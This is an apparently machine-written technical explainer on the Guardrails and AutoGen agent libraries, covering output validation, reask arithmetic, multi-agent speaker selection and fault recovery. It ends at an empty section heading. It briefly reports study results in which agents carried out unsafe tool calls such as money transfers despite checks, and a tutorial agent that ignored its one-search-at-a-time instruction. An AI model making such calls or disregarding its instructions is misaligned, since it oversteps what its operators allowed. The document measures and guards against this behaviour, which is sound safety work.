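# AutoGen and Guardrails: checking outputs, structuring conversations, and recovering from faults

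## Agents, orchestration layers and the two tools

Guardrails and AutoGen are open-source libraries for building applications on large language models. Developers place both in the layer between a model and an application. Guardrails checks a model's output against rules that a developer sets. AutoGen organises several model-driven programs into a conversation so that they can divide a task. Neither library ensures that a task survives a failed tool, a lost reply or a crashed process.

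### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text, so other software must act on that text to look something up or change a record. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next step, often by calling tools, which are functions that a developer has written. A tool call is a structured request in which the model names a function and its inputs. Ordinary code then runs the function.

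In an example from the documentation of AG2, a framework descended from AutoGen, a developer gives an agent a Python function called `get_weekday`, which takes a date and returns the day of the week. A user says they were born on 25 March 1995 and asks what day that was. The model outputs a request to run `get_weekday` on that date. AG2 runs the function and passes the result, "Saturday", back to the model, which can then answer. On a harder question, the model might request another tool call instead, and the cycle would repeat until the model wrote an answer or the surrounding code stopped the cycle.

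The model never runs anything itself. Ordinary software carries out its request and returns the result, often over a network, and can fail in the ordinary ways. A failure in `get_weekday` hardly matters, because the code can run the function again. Retrying is riskier with many other useful tools. Sending an email, charging a card or opening a support ticket has a side effect, a lasting change outside the program, so a second attempt may produce a second email or a second charge.

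The loop is simple, and most of the engineering goes into the software around it. *What's new in Microsoft Agent Framework* (Taylor, 2026) lists what an agent needs to complete useful work: an interface for its users, memory beyond the current conversation, a suitable environment for running code, and a way to recover from interruptions. Other needs can include checks on the model's output, which other code may have to read, and a rule for whose turn it is when an application uses more than one agent. This surrounding software is usually called the orchestration layer. It sits between the model and the application and determines which models and tools run, in what order, and with what checks.

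### A support agent as an example

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. A customer writes that a lamp arrived cracked and asks for a replacement. The agent reads the email, opens a ticket in the shop's ticketing system and writes a reply.

The model receives the email and a description of a tool called `open_ticket`. It responds with a request to run that tool, with the customer's address and a one-line summary of the complaint as inputs. The shop's code sends these to the ticketing system, which creates ticket 4812 and returns the number. The model receives the number and writes a reply that quotes it, and the code sends the reply. A correct run has two side effects, one ticket and one email, and the number in the email matches the ticket.

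### Where Guardrails came from

Guardrails is a Python library from Guardrails AI, which Shreya Rajpal, Diego Oppenheimer, Safeer Mohiuddin and Zayd Simjee founded in 2023, according to AI Engineer's *Snowglobe*. Ecosyste.ms dates the code repository to 29 January 2023 and lists its licence as the permissive Apache 2.0. In *What is Guardrails?*, Guardrails AI says the library checks a model's inputs and outputs and helps developers get structured data from the model. Each check is a validator, a function that passes or fails a piece of text, and developers combine validators into an object called a Guard. Guardrails AI (2023) compared a Guard to a firewall around the application.

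In the examples on the Guardrails AI package page, each Guard checks a single string and either passes or rejects it. A Guard with a telephone-number pattern passes "123-456-7890" and rejects "1234-789-0000". Another checks for toxic language and the names of competitors, including Apple. It passes a sentence about an apple a day keeping the doctor away and rejects a rude one about Apple's new iPhone.

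### Where AutoGen came from

AutoGen began at Microsoft Research, in collaboration with Penn State University and the University of Washington. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) introduced it in August 2023 as a framework for building applications from multiple agents that "converse with each other to accomplish tasks". Its developers first built it inside FLAML, an open-source project for automated machine learning, and moved it to its own repository that October. An AutoGen agent may draw on a language model, tools, human input, or a mixture of these. In a group chat, the agents share one message history and take turns adding to it.

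People used several agents partly for convenience and partly for performance. In a talk that Microsoft published alongside the paper by Wu and colleagues, the researcher Adam Fourney used an example from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants: how many nonindigenous crocodiles were found in Florida from 2000 through 2020? Answering it means finding a government database, querying it, opening the reports for two species and adding the two counts, five and one. Fourney's group gave such questions to a team of four agents: a general assistant, a web browser, a terminal that could run code, and an orchestrator that oversaw the others. In March 2024 the team took first place on the GAIA leaderboard by about 8 points. That result is now old, and it is better evidence of why people took up AutoGen than of whether four agents still beat one.

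Users of the early versions asked for more modular code and better support for debugging and scaling. Microsoft responded by completely redesigning AutoGen as version 0.4, which it released in full in January 2025. AutoGen's history also splits at this redesign.

### What has become of AutoGen

Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, two of AutoGen's creators, started a separate project, AG2, from version 0.2.34 of the original code instead of joining Microsoft's redesign, according to AgentWiki's *AG2*. The split was not entirely friendly. Microsoft's *Clarification Regarding AutoGen Forks*, a November 2024 reply to Wang and Wu, described confusion about the forks, changed access to the published packages, and team members who had lost permission to take part in the project's Discord server.

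In October 2025, Microsoft launched Microsoft Agent Framework, which combines ideas from AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, the company's more conservative toolkit for connecting models to business systems (Microsoft, 2025). In the same announcement, Microsoft said that open-source agent frameworks lacked long-running durability, among other things, and conceded that AutoGen and Semantic Kernel "each had gaps". Microsoft released version 1.0 of the new framework on 3 April 2026, with long-term support and checkpointing, which saves progress so that a program can resume from it (Microsoft, 2026). The company urged AutoGen's users to migrate.

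AutoGen's status changed in two steps, which accounts that mention only "maintenance mode" tend to blur. When its successor appeared, the AutoGen maintainer Eric Zhu, in *AutoGen Update*, promised continued critical bug fixes and security patches but no significant new features. Microsoft told VentureBeat much the same. The present README of Microsoft's *AutoGen* describes the project as "community managed going forward", warns that responses may be limited, restricts contributions to bug fixes, security patches and documentation, and directs new users to Agent Framework. This wording probably dates from 6 April 2026, when a contributor updated the maintenance banner, according to the commit history on Morph. AutoGen will therefore probably not gain the recovery features it lacks, and existing bugs will be fixed only if someone in the community takes them up.

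The AG2 project, commonly described as the continuation of the older AutoGen, has two packages, and since the summer of 2026 only AG2 Classic has fit that description. It keeps the original classes and is still maintained. Wang and Wu (2026), in *ag2 1.3.4*, list a version 1.0 of the main package, `ag2`, from 27 July 2026 and warn that it is "not a drop-in upgrade". Version 1.0 has a new agent model and replaces group chats with a different mechanism. Old code that uses `import autogen` no longer works with the current `ag2`.

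| Project | Python import | Relation to the 2023 design | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 Classic | `autogen` | Continues it | Maintained by AG2's volunteers |
| AG2 1.0 and later | `ag2` | New design by two of the original creators | In active development |
| AutoGen 0.4 and later | `autogen_agentchat` | Microsoft's redesign | Community-managed, fixes only |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | `agent_framework` | Successor to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel | In active development, with long-term support |

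### What has become of Guardrails

Pages of the Guardrails documentation, among them Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, now direct readers to an index on snowglobe.so that covers both the Guardrails library and Snowglobe, a separate product from the same company. According to Guardrails AI's *Overview*, Snowglobe creates synthetic users with various goals and personalities and has them talk to a chatbot to find problems before the chatbot goes into service. On PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, a single organisation publishes the library, its validators and the Snowglobe software, each under its own name.

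In 2026, with version 0.11.0, Guardrails AI moved its validators to PyPI as ordinary packages. Its *Migrating to 0.11.0* gives 6 August 2026 as the final cutoff for the company's private validator registry and for its hosted inference service, which ran validators' models on the company's servers. Applications that used the hosted service need to run those models elsewhere.

In May an attacker published a malicious version of the library, 0.10.1. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-45758*, security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. Users of 0.10.1 should move to 0.10.2.

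Stanciuc (2026), in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*, reported on 9 September that Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, had acquired Guardrails AI. The Apache licence allows anyone to keep using and modifying the code already published, but it does not oblige Harvey to keep developing it.

### Checking text and choosing speakers

In the cracked-lamp example, the shop could use Guardrails to check the text of the reply before it goes out. One validator might require a ticket number in the right format, and another might reject any promise of a refund. If the draft fails, Guardrails can raise an error or send the draft back to the model with the reason, a step its documentation calls a reask.

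The shop would use AutoGen if it divided the work among several agents. One might read the email, another open the ticket, and a third review the draft. AutoGen would pass messages between them and determine who speaks next and when the conversation stops. The reviewing agent may well catch a bad sentence, so the results can overlap with those of Guardrails. But the agent judges the sentence based on its instructions, and AutoGen only gives it a turn to respond.

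Guardrails can confirm that "4812" has the form of a ticket number, and AutoGen can ensure that the ticket agent takes its turn before the reviewer. Neither step involves the ticketing system, so neither establishes that ticket 4812 exists or that it is the only one.

### Faults, recovery and guarantees

A runtime fault is something that goes wrong during execution, such as a timeout, a tool error, a lost reply or a crash. A rude or mistaken sentence from a model that ran normally is a bad output, not a runtime fault. In the shop's case, the ticketing system might reject the request with an error message, which is easy to handle because the failure is explicit. It might instead open the ticket but lose its connection before returning the number. The agent cannot distinguish this from a request that never arrived. If the code tries again, the customer may end up with two tickets, and if it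 gives up, the agent may report a failure that did not occur.

Recovery means bringing an interrupted task to a correct end state, or to a known safe one, with no missing or repeated side effects. For the lamp, the correct end state is one ticket and one reply that quotes it. A safe state might be a note asking a member of staff to check whether the ticket exists, with no email sent in the meantime. A retry may not achieve this, and restarting a crashed program is only the first step. One more thorough method is durable execution, which records each completed step outside the running process so that another process can continue.

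A guarantee is a property that the software's design ensures under stated conditions, as opposed to one that usually holds. Developers of these tools use the word freely. In the package description for an early release, 0.3.0, Guardrails AI offered "structure, type and quality guarantees" for model outputs. Its example prompts a model to explain a bank run in 200 to 280 characters and supply a link for further reading. Guardrails prompts the model again if the explanation has the wrong length, and removes the link if it does not work. The printed result has an explanation of just over 200 characters and an empty space where the link should be.

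No dead link reached the user, as the rule required, but the user still did not get the link. The library ensured a property of the value it returned, which is less than ensuring that the task succeeded. Quality checks ensure even less, because some validators use a language model to judge the text, and that model can be wrong. A Guard can then ensure only that the text passed that particular validator.

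### Three questions about a finished run

Three questions about an agent's work are easy to confuse: whether the output is well formed, whether the conversation is in order, and whether the task ended correctly.

Suppose the first call to `open_ticket` creates ticket 4812 but the response gets lost. The code calls the tool again, and the ticketing system creates ticket 4813. The agent writes a polite reply quoting 4813, in the right format and with no promise of a refund, so the Guard passes it. The agents have spoken in the correct order and the reviewer has approved the draft, but the shop now has two tickets for one lamp and may send two replacements.

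If the process crashes just after the ticket opens, the conversation was in order up to that point and there is no reply for a Guard to examine, but the customer hears nothing. A task can also end correctly, judged by its side effects, while its output fails validation. For example, an agent may open exactly one ticket and send exactly one email with the right number in it, but the email may break the shop's rule on length.

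## How Guardrails checks and repairs an output

A Guard starts from the developer's description of the output. For a plain reply to a customer, this may be just a list of validators. When other code has to read the output, the developer usually adds a schema, which lists the fields the output must have and the type of each. In Python, developers often write the schema as a class in Pydantic, a library for describing and checking data.

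Suppose the shop from the lamp example also has its model turn each complaint into a replacement order. An order has an item and a quantity, and the warehouse accepts between one and ten of an item per order. The developer could write:

```python
class ReplacementOrder(BaseModel):
    item: str
    quantity: int = Field(
        validators=[ValidRange(min=1, max=10, on_fail="fix")]
    )

guard = Guard.for_pydantic(ReplacementOrder)
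```

Guardrails AI's *Valid Range* (2024) describes `ValidRange`, which passes any number between two limits, inclusive. The `on_fail` setting determines what Guardrails does with a number outside that range.

### One output, step by step

A café writes to the shop that twelve desk lamps arrived cracked. The model needs to see the schema as well as the complaint. Guardrails AI's *Generate structured data* gives two ways to do this that work with most models: the developer can present the schema as a tool that the model must call, or write it into the prompt. Suppose the model responds with "Here is the order:" and then the following JSON, a common text format for structured data:

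`{"item": "desk lamp", "quantity": "12", "mood": "annoyed"}`

Guardrails parses this output in three steps, described in a Guardrails AI design note on the validation loop. It first extracts the JSON and discards the words around it. It then removes any field the schema does not allow, here `mood`. Finally, it converts values of the wrong type where it can, so the text "12" becomes the number 12. If the model call fails, there is nothing to parse and the loop ends with an exception.

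Next, Guardrails compares the parsed output with the schema. If the model had left out the quantity, the Guard would have skipped the validators and, if the developer allowed reasks, asked the model for a new order. Skipping the validators saves money because some of them run large models, while comparing fields takes little computation. The café's order has both fields with the right types, so Guardrails runs `ValidRange`, and the quantity fails.

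A failure result always includes an error message, which in this example is "Value 12 is greater than 10." According to Guardrails AI's *Validation*, it may also include a corrected value and the positions of the text that caused the failure.

The parsing steps deal with a common problem. In *AgentFixer*, a study from IBM Research, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) attribute nearly 38% of the task failures they observed in production agent systems to parsing problems, typically malformed JSON and missing fields.

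### What Guardrails does after a failed check

Each validator has its own `on_fail` setting, so one failed check can stop the program while another only leaves a log entry. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* lists eight actions. The table shows what each would do with the café's quantity of 12. The last column shows which actions Guardrails AI lists as working with streaming, where an application displays text while the model is still writing it.

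| Action | Effect on a quantity of 12 when the limit is 10 | Streaming |
|---|---|---|
| `noop` | Leaves 12 in place and logs the failure | Yes |
| `exception` | Raises an error, so the application gets no order | Yes |
| `reask` | Sends the error message to the model, which writes a new order | No |
| `fix` | Replaces 12 with the validator's corrected value | No |
| `filter` | Removes the quantity and keeps the item | No |
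| `refrain` | Returns an empty result instead of the order | No |
| `fix_reask` | Applies the fix, checks the new value, and reasks only if that fails too | No |
| `custom` | Runs a function that the developer has written | Not listed |

The default action is `noop`, short for "no operation". If a developer adds a validator without choosing an action, Guardrails records each failure but still passes the bad output on. Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* gives an example in which a validator looks for personal information in a sentence containing a name and an email address. Under `noop`, the Guard returns the sentence unchanged and sets a field called `validation_passed` to false. The check has no effect unless the application reads that field. The setting is still useful for trying out a new validator, because the developer can count its false alarms before allowing it to block anything.

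For a reask, Guardrails builds a new prompt from the validators' error messages. The model then rewrites either the whole output or only the fields that failed. With a Pydantic schema, it rewrites the whole output by default, so it may break a field that was already correct. A reask can also produce text that passes the check but doesn't give the user what they asked for. In another of the company's examples, a user asks for a made-up person and email address, and the validator for personal information rejects the first response. After one reask, the model returns a polite message that passes the check but has placeholders instead of the name and email address.

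A custom function receives the failed value and the validator's result, and Guardrails uses whatever the function returns as the validated output. One function in the documentation, for example, returns "CUSTOM LOGIC COMPLETE!". Guardrails AI recommends exceptions over reasks and fixes as an application grows more complex, because the developer's code can then handle each kind of failure differently.

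When several validators run concurrently and fail the same field, any `exception` takes effect first, because Guardrails raises it as soon as that validator fails. If none raises an exception, `filter` and `refrain` take precedence over `reask`, which takes precedence over `fix`. A developer who sets one validator to fix a field and another to filter it will therefore lose the field if both fail.

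Guardrails reasks the model once by default, so the model gets two tries unless the developer allows more. If the last try fails, according to Guardrails AI's *Guards*, the returned object has `validation_passed` set to false and includes an error message, the model's raw output and the reask that Guardrails would have sent next. Its `validated_output` field may hold invalid data, so code that uses this field without first checking whether validation passed can send a bad order to the warehouse.

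Streaming limits the actions available when validation fails, because the user may already have read the failing text. Guardrails AI's *Streaming* explains that, by default, a validator waits for about a sentence of text before it runs. An exception can then stop the rest of a reply but cannot remove the sentences already sent.

Guardrails AI's pages conflict on whether `fix` works with streaming. In January 2024, Guardrails AI (2024) listed it as working, along with `refrain`, `filter` and `noop`, but the table above follows a page that rules it out. According to Guardrails AI's *Handling Fix Results for Streaming in Guardrails*, Guardrails waits until every validator has produced its corrected text and then merges the corrections, which occasionally gives odd results where two of them overlap. Anyone who needs fixes in a stream should test them on the installed version.

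### How a fix can make a correct value wrong

With `on_fail="fix"`, Guardrails replaces the café's 12 with the validator's corrected value. If that value is the nearest limit, the order changes to ten lamps. Ten is a whole number within the permitted range, but the repair has introduced an error, because the model had correctly extracted 12 from the complaint.

The application may get no warning that `fix` has changed a value. When the company applies `fix` to its example with the name and email address, `validation_passed` is true because the corrected text satisfies the rule. The shop's code would likewise receive a valid order for ten lamps, and the original 12 would appear only in the raw output and the logs.

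Guardrails AI uses nearly the same arrangement in its documentation. A model summarises a fast-food order, and a validator with `on_fail="fix"` keeps each quantity between 1 and 10. The sample order of a burger, two large fries and a Coke Zero is within that range, but an order of twelve burgers would exceed it.

Programmers outside AI call this problem silent clipping. PyMeasure is a Python library that controls laboratory instruments. *Validator functions*, part of its documentation, describes a validator that moves an out-of-range value to the closest limit without raising an error. The documentation warns that a device may then receive a different value from the one the user set, and recommends a strict check by default.

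A reask may do no better here. The message "Value 12 is greater than 10" may lead the model to write a smaller number, although nothing in the café's email supports one. The limit comes from the warehouse, so the right response is to split the order in two or ask a member of staff. Raising an exception allows the application to do either. Fixes are safer when the correct value can be worked out from the incorrect one, as when a validator converts text to lower case.

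### Why a schema cannot test truth

A schema cannot confirm that the café's quantity is correct, just as it cannot confirm that ticket 4812 exists. Any whole number from 1 to 10 satisfies the shop's rule, whatever the café wrote. Narrowing the range does not help, because it would still contain many wrong values.

To check whether a value is true, a validator has to compare it with something the developer supplies. Guardrails lets developers pass extra data to a validator along with the value. The shop could pass in the café's email and write a validator that looks for the quantity there. This works if the email says "12", but recognizing "a dozen" takes more code, and the validator would accept a wrong quantity if the café had miscounted. For longer text, the comparison may require another model. Guardrails AI mentions a validator called `provenance_llm` that can remove sentences it flags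 as likely invented by a model.

### Enforcing the format during writing

Guardrails normally checks an output after the model has written it, while constrained decoding enforces a format as the model writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding sets the probability to zero for any token that would break the format. For example, when the format requires a whole number next, the software can pick a digit but not a letter. If the model finishes before hitting a length limit, the output fits the format and needs no reask for malformed JSON.

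The technique requires control over how the software picks tokens, which is easy when the model runs on the developer's own computer but harder when it is behind a company's interface. For that reason, Guardrails AI suggested in July 2024 that the technique might suit only local models. Guardrails supports it for models from Hugging Face, a public model repository, through a tool called JSONFormer. Remote services have since partly caught up, and Mulian and colleagues note that model providers now offer structured outputs that conform to a schema.

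Constrained decoding prevents formatting errors that a Guard could only find afterwards. A Guard can check things a format cannot express, such as whether a reply is rude or consistent with the customer's email. But constrained decoding can hide an error that a Guard would catch. If the shop wrote the limit of ten into the format, the model could not write 12 for the café's order and would have to produce a permitted number. The log would contain neither a failed check nor the 12.

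### How validators go wrong

A range check is exact, but many rules are harder to put into code. Guardrails AI illustrates the on-fail actions with a toy validator for toxic language that searches for two swear words, one of them "damn". Under `fix`, it deletes the word, so "damn you!" becomes "you!". It would also wrongly reject "a damning report" and change it to "a ing report", and it would miss "Damn you!" because the search is case-sensitive.

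Guardrails AI's *Custom validators* covers validators built on a trained classifier or a second language model. These can tell "damning" from "damn", but their mistakes are harder to predict from reading the code. Langflow, which makes a visual tool for building AI applications, warns that such checks "can produce false positives or miss some violations" and advises against relying on them alone.

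In February 2025, Guardrails AI launched its own benchmark, the Guardrails Index, which compares the performance and speed of 24 guardrails in six categories. Even an accurate benchmark may not predict how well a validator will work on a particular shop's emails. The shop can find out by labelling a few hundred of its own outputs by hand and counting the validator's misses and false alarms.

### The arithmetic of reasks

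The miss rate largely determines how much a Guard with reasks can achieve. Let *p* be the chance that the model writes a bad output, and *d* the chance that the Guard detects a given bad output. Assume for now that the Guard never rejects a good output and that the tries are independent.

On any one try, the Guard rejects the output with probability *pd*, so it accepts with probability 1 − *pd*. It accepts a bad output with probability *p*(1 − *d*). The share of bad outputs among those it accepts is therefore

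*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

With *k* reasks the model has *k* + 1 tries, and the Guard rejects them all with probability (*pd*)^(*k*+1).

Suppose one output in five is bad, the Guard detects 90% of bad outputs, and the developer allows two reasks. Then *pd* is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The share of accepted outputs that are bad is 0.02 / 0.82, or 2.4%, and the Guard rejects all three tries with probability 0.18³, or 0.6%. Out of 1,000 complaints, about 6 would end without an accepted order. The Guard would accept the other 994, and about 24 of those would be bad, compared with about 200 bad orders without a Guard.

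The first formula does not include the number of reasks. Allowing five reasks instead of two would cut the complaints that end without an order to about 3 in 100,000, but 2.4% of the accepted orders would still be bad. Better detection would lower that share, to about 0.25% if the Guard detected 99% of bad outputs.

False alarms mainly raise the cost. If the Guard also rejects a tenth of good outputs, the chance that it rejects any one try rises from 18% to 26%. About 1.8% of complaints then end without an order, three times as many as before, and the bad share of accepted orders rises slightly, to 2.7%.

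### Why repeated tries are not independent

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this calculation. A reask goes to the same model with the same complaint. If the café's email was confusing the first time, it is still confusing, and the model may well repeat its mistake.

In an extreme case, the model always fails on one complaint in five and never fails on the rest, so the overall rate of bad outputs is still 20%. If the Guard has a 90% chance of detecting each bad output, it rejects all three tries for 0.2 × 0.9³, or 14.6%, of complaints, compared with 0.6% under independence. Extra reasks do harm in this case because each reask on a difficult complaint produces another bad order that the Guard may accept. The bad share of accepted orders rises from 2.4% to 6.3%. Most applications probably fall between this case and independence, and the error message in a reask can make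 the second try better than the first.

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) measured how much retries help. All three work at Responsible AI Labs, which offers the RAIL Guard software as open-source packages, so they were testing their own product. They gave 1,200 prompts from six fields, including healthcare, law and programming, to four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Their software scored each output from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency, and they counted an overall score below 7 as a failure. Of 4,276 usable outputs, 426 (10.0%) failed.

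The researchers then had the models retry the failed prompts up to three times without feedback, which rescued 49.1% of the outputs. If each try had an independent 10% chance of failing, three retries would have rescued 99.9%. Much of the gap arises because failures cluster in certain kinds of request, but this does not seem to account for all of it. The highest failure rate for any model in any field was 46.1%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on programming. Independent retries at that rate would rescue about 90% of failures, but retries rescued only 33.1% of programming failures across all the models.

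### Retrying, repairing and rewriting

The same 426 failures also went through two feedback methods. In one, the original model received the scores and tried to repair its own output. In the other, a separate model that the company had tuned for safety used the scores to rewrite the output. Each method ran for up to three rounds. GPT-5.2 then rated the usefulness of the results from 1 to 5.

| Method | Reached the threshold, all eight qualities | Reached it, five qualities | Usefulness |
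|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Repair by the original model | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Rewriting by a separate model | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The column for five qualities leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity. Between 82% and 93% of all outputs fell short on each of these, whichever model wrote them. Verma and colleagues argue that rewriting individual outputs cannot solve such a general problem.

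Their main comparison is between pass rates of 96.9% for rewriting and 49.1% for retrying, which they call block-and-retry. Rewriting differs from retrying in two ways, because it adds feedback and uses a different model. That model had instructions to satisfy the same eight qualities that the company's software scores, so a high pass rate is less surprising. Rewriting also made the outputs less useful, lowering the average rating by 22.3%, from 4.70 for the original failed outputs to 3.65.

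A Guardrails reask most resembles the middle row, in which the same model tries again after being given the reasons for its failure. In that row, feedback raised the success rate by 11 percentage points on all eight qualities and by 7 points on the five, with no measurable loss of usefulness. The gain is modest, and 21 of the 169 outputs that never reached the threshold this way ended up worse than they began. All of these scores come from software, and the researchers leave a comparison with human judges to future work.

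### The tool-call experiment

Verma and colleagues also tested whether checks prevent harmful actions. They wrote 400 scenarios in which an agent could call tools for tasks such as moving money, reading health records or administering a computer system. Three annotators agreed on which actions were safe. The researchers ran each of the four models through every scenario under four arrangements, for 6,400 runs.

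With no check, agents carried out an unsafe tool call in 10.6% of runs. Checking only the agent's text lowered this to 8.1%, and checking each proposed call before it ran lowered it to 7.7%. When the agent could also revise its plan after a blocked call, the rate was 7.1%. In their abstract, the researchers credit checks before tool calls with a 33% reduction, but that figure includes the effect of plan revisions, and the checks alone reduced the rate by 27%. The differences among the three kinds of protection could be due to chance, so the experiment offers fair evidence that checking calls is better than no check, but little evidence that it is better than checking text.

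The best choice also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an unsafe rate of 2.4% when the software checked its text and 6.8% when the software checked its tool calls, apparently because this model seldom calls a tool after refusing in words. GPT-5.3 had the highest unsafe rate without protection, 16.8%, and checking its tool calls lowered that only to 13.2%.

The checks interfered little with legitimate work. The researchers reported false alarm rates between 1.7% and 2.2%, and agents completed about 70% of tasks under every arrangement. Misses were far more common. Judging by the overall rates, nearly three quarters of the unsafe calls still went through when the software checked each one, a detection rate of about 27%. At that rate, about 15% of the accepted outputs in the earlier calculation would be bad, instead of 2.4%.

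## How AutoGen structures a conversation

Guardrails examines outputs one at a time, while AutoGen controls the exchange between agents.

### The 2023 design

Wu and colleagues built the first version of AutoGen around conversable agents, programs that each have a role and can exchange messages. The library came with two ready-made kinds. An assistant agent uses a language model to write answers or code. A user proxy agent acts for the user. It can ask a person for input, and if it gets none, it runs any code in the assistant's last message.

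When an agent receives a message, it automatically runs a function called `generate_reply` and sends back the result, unless a termination condition (a rule that ends the conversation) applies. This is enough for two agents to write and debug a program. The assistant writes the program, the proxy runs it and returns the error message, and the assistant corrects it. The assistant's default instructions tell the model to reply "TERMINATE" when it has finished, and developers can also cap the number of automatic replies.

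With three or more agents, AutoGen also needs a rule for who replies. In the 2023 version, a group-chat manager repeatedly uses a language model to select a speaker, collects that agent's response and broadcasts it to the others. In a pilot on 12 hand-written tasks, Wu and colleagues found that a selection prompt worded as a role-playing game often led to more successes and fewer model calls than a prompt about the task alone. Twelve tasks are too few to settle which prompt is better. The default prompt in a November 2024 version of Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams* still begins with the role-playing game wording.

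The original group chat is still available in AG2 Classic, with a documented default limit of ten rounds. If the model's output names no agent or more than one, the manager prompts the model again, up to twice by default.

### One turn in the later versions

Suppose the shop divides its complaints work among three agents: one that can call `open_ticket`, one that drafts replies and one that reviews drafts. Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat* describes the cycle that such a team follows in the redesigned AutoGen:

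1. The manager selects a speaker. It can do this by sending a model the conversation so far, with each agent's name and description.
2. The selected agent writes a message or calls a tool.
3. AutoGen publishes the agent's response to all the other participants.
4. The manager checks the termination condition and, if the chat has not met it, begins another turn.

By default, an agent that calls a tool returns the tool's output as its response. If `open_ticket` returns only "4812", the drafting agent receives just that number. The developer can instead have the model write a sentence about the result, but this takes another model call, and the model might miscopy the number.

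Agents in a group chat share only the chat message from each response, according to Microsoft's source code for `_base_group_chat`. The request to `open_ticket`, with the address and summary that the model supplied, goes into the run's log but not to the other agents. A reviewing agent therefore cannot tell from the conversation whether the ticket has the right address.

When the chat ends, AutoGen returns the messages and the reason for stopping. The team keeps its history so that a second task can continue from the first. If the shop reuses a team for the next customer without calling `reset()`, the previous customer's complaint will still be in the agents' context.

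### Ways to choose the next speaker

AutoGen has several kinds of team, which differ mainly in how they choose speakers.

| Team | What determines the next speaker | Extra model call to choose |
|---|---|---|
| `RoundRobinGroupChat` | The order in which the developer listed the agents | No |
| `SelectorGroupChat` | A model that reads the history, or a function that the developer writes | Yes, unless the function chooses |
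| `Swarm` | The current speaker, by handing off to another agent | No |
| `GraphFlow` | Connections that the developer defines between agents | No |

For the cracked lamp, round-robin order puts the ticket first, then the draft, then the review, which should work if the reviewer accepts the draft. After a rejection, the ticket agent speaks next and may open a second ticket unless its model detects that there is nothing for it to do.

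When a model picks the next speaker, the team can go straight back to the drafting agent. The model can also pick badly, for instance by choosing the drafting agent before a ticket exists. Developers can reduce this risk with a selector function, which is ordinary code that examines the messages and returns the next agent's name. If it returns nothing, the model chooses. In Microsoft's example, the function gives a planning agent the next turn each time another agent speaks. The shop could write one that returns the ticket agent's name until a ticket number appears in the messages.

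Mintlify's *multi agent workflows* explains that agents in a Swarm team hand off to each other based on context. An agent hands off by making a special tool call, and remains the speaker if it doesn't make one. The speaking order therefore depends on the judgement of the current speaker's model. This suits customer service, where a general agent may recognise a billing question and pass it to a specialist.

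`GraphFlow` gives the developer the most control. According to the current edition of Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams*, each connection runs from one agent to another and may have a condition, a piece of text that must appear in the last message. An agent can wait for all the agents that lead to it or start after any one of them. The shop could connect the reviewer to a sending agent on the word "approve" and back to the drafting agent on the word "revise". However, the message "I cannot approve this" would also meet the condition for sending, because it contains the word "approve".

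A graph may contain loops, such as a cycle of drafting and reviewing. AutoGen rejects a loop unless at least one of its connections is conditional, but it cannot confirm that the condition will ever be met. Microsoft marks the feature as experimental and warns that its interface will change, though AutoGen now accepts only fixes and documentation.

### What the code enforces

AutoGen uses ordinary code to enforce several rules for a conversation. A team must have at least one agent, and no two agents may share a name. Each message must belong to a registered type, such as plain text or a structured message with set fields. A running team cannot start a second task. In a round-robin team, the agents speak in the listed order regardless of what their models output.

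The code can also limit a conversation's length, but only if the developer sets a limit. In the redesigned version, the maximum number of turns and the termination condition are both unset by default. A round-robin or selector team with neither has no rule to stop it.

Everything else depends on the models, including whether an answer is correct and whether an agent stays in its role. Developers write instructions for this in prompts, but models do not always follow them. In Microsoft's tutorial, a team looks up basketball statistics, and the search agent's instructions allow only one search call at a time. In the second sample run, the agent requests two searches at once and AutoGen executes both, though the text does not comment on this. The extra search is harmless, but the same mistake with `open_ticket` would create two tickets.

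Stopping a conversation combines the two kinds of control. The tutorial's team stops when a message contains "TERMINATE" or the conversation reaches 25 messages. Code enforces both rules, but the first depends on a model writing the keyword. An agent that writes "I will say TERMINATE once the ticket is open" will end the chat before opening the ticket. If the model never writes the word, the chat ends at 25 messages, whether or not the task is finished. An application should therefore check the stop reason before using the result, as it should check `validation_passed` after a Guard has run.

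*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agent systems go wrong, describes some systems that stop before completing the necessary steps and others in which an agent keeps delegating to further agents until it hits a depth limit or a timeout.

### The cost of a shared history

Language models read their input afresh on each call, so an agent in a group chat reads the whole conversation every time it speaks. Suppose the task is 200 tokens long and each message is another 200. The first speaker reads 200 tokens, the second reads 400, and the twentieth reads 4,000. Over 20 turns the agents read

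200 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 200 × 210 = 42,000 tokens

and write 4,000. In general, *T* turns with messages of *m* tokens require reading *mT*(*T* + 1)/2 tokens, so doubling the length of a conversation nearly quadruples the reading. Forty turns would mean 164,000 tokens read for 8,000 written.

Using a model to choose each speaker roughly doubles the number of input tokens, because that model also processes the conversation history before each turn. In the first run of Microsoft's basketball example, the agents made six model calls, which used 2,598 input tokens and 459 output tokens, excluding the calls that selected the speakers.

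A single agent that took 20 steps with a growing history would also read 42,000 tokens. A team adds the selection calls, each agent's separate instructions, and any messages that the agents write only to coordinate. These coordinating messages use many tokens because every later speaker reads them too.

Developers can slow the growth in cost by showing each agent less of the conversation. In *PACE*, a method for comparing teams with single agents at equal cost, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) analyzes debates in which several agents answer in rounds. The cost rises in proportion to the number of rounds if each agent reads only its peers' messages from the previous round, but with the square of that number if each agent reads all the earlier rounds.

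### The experiments of 2023

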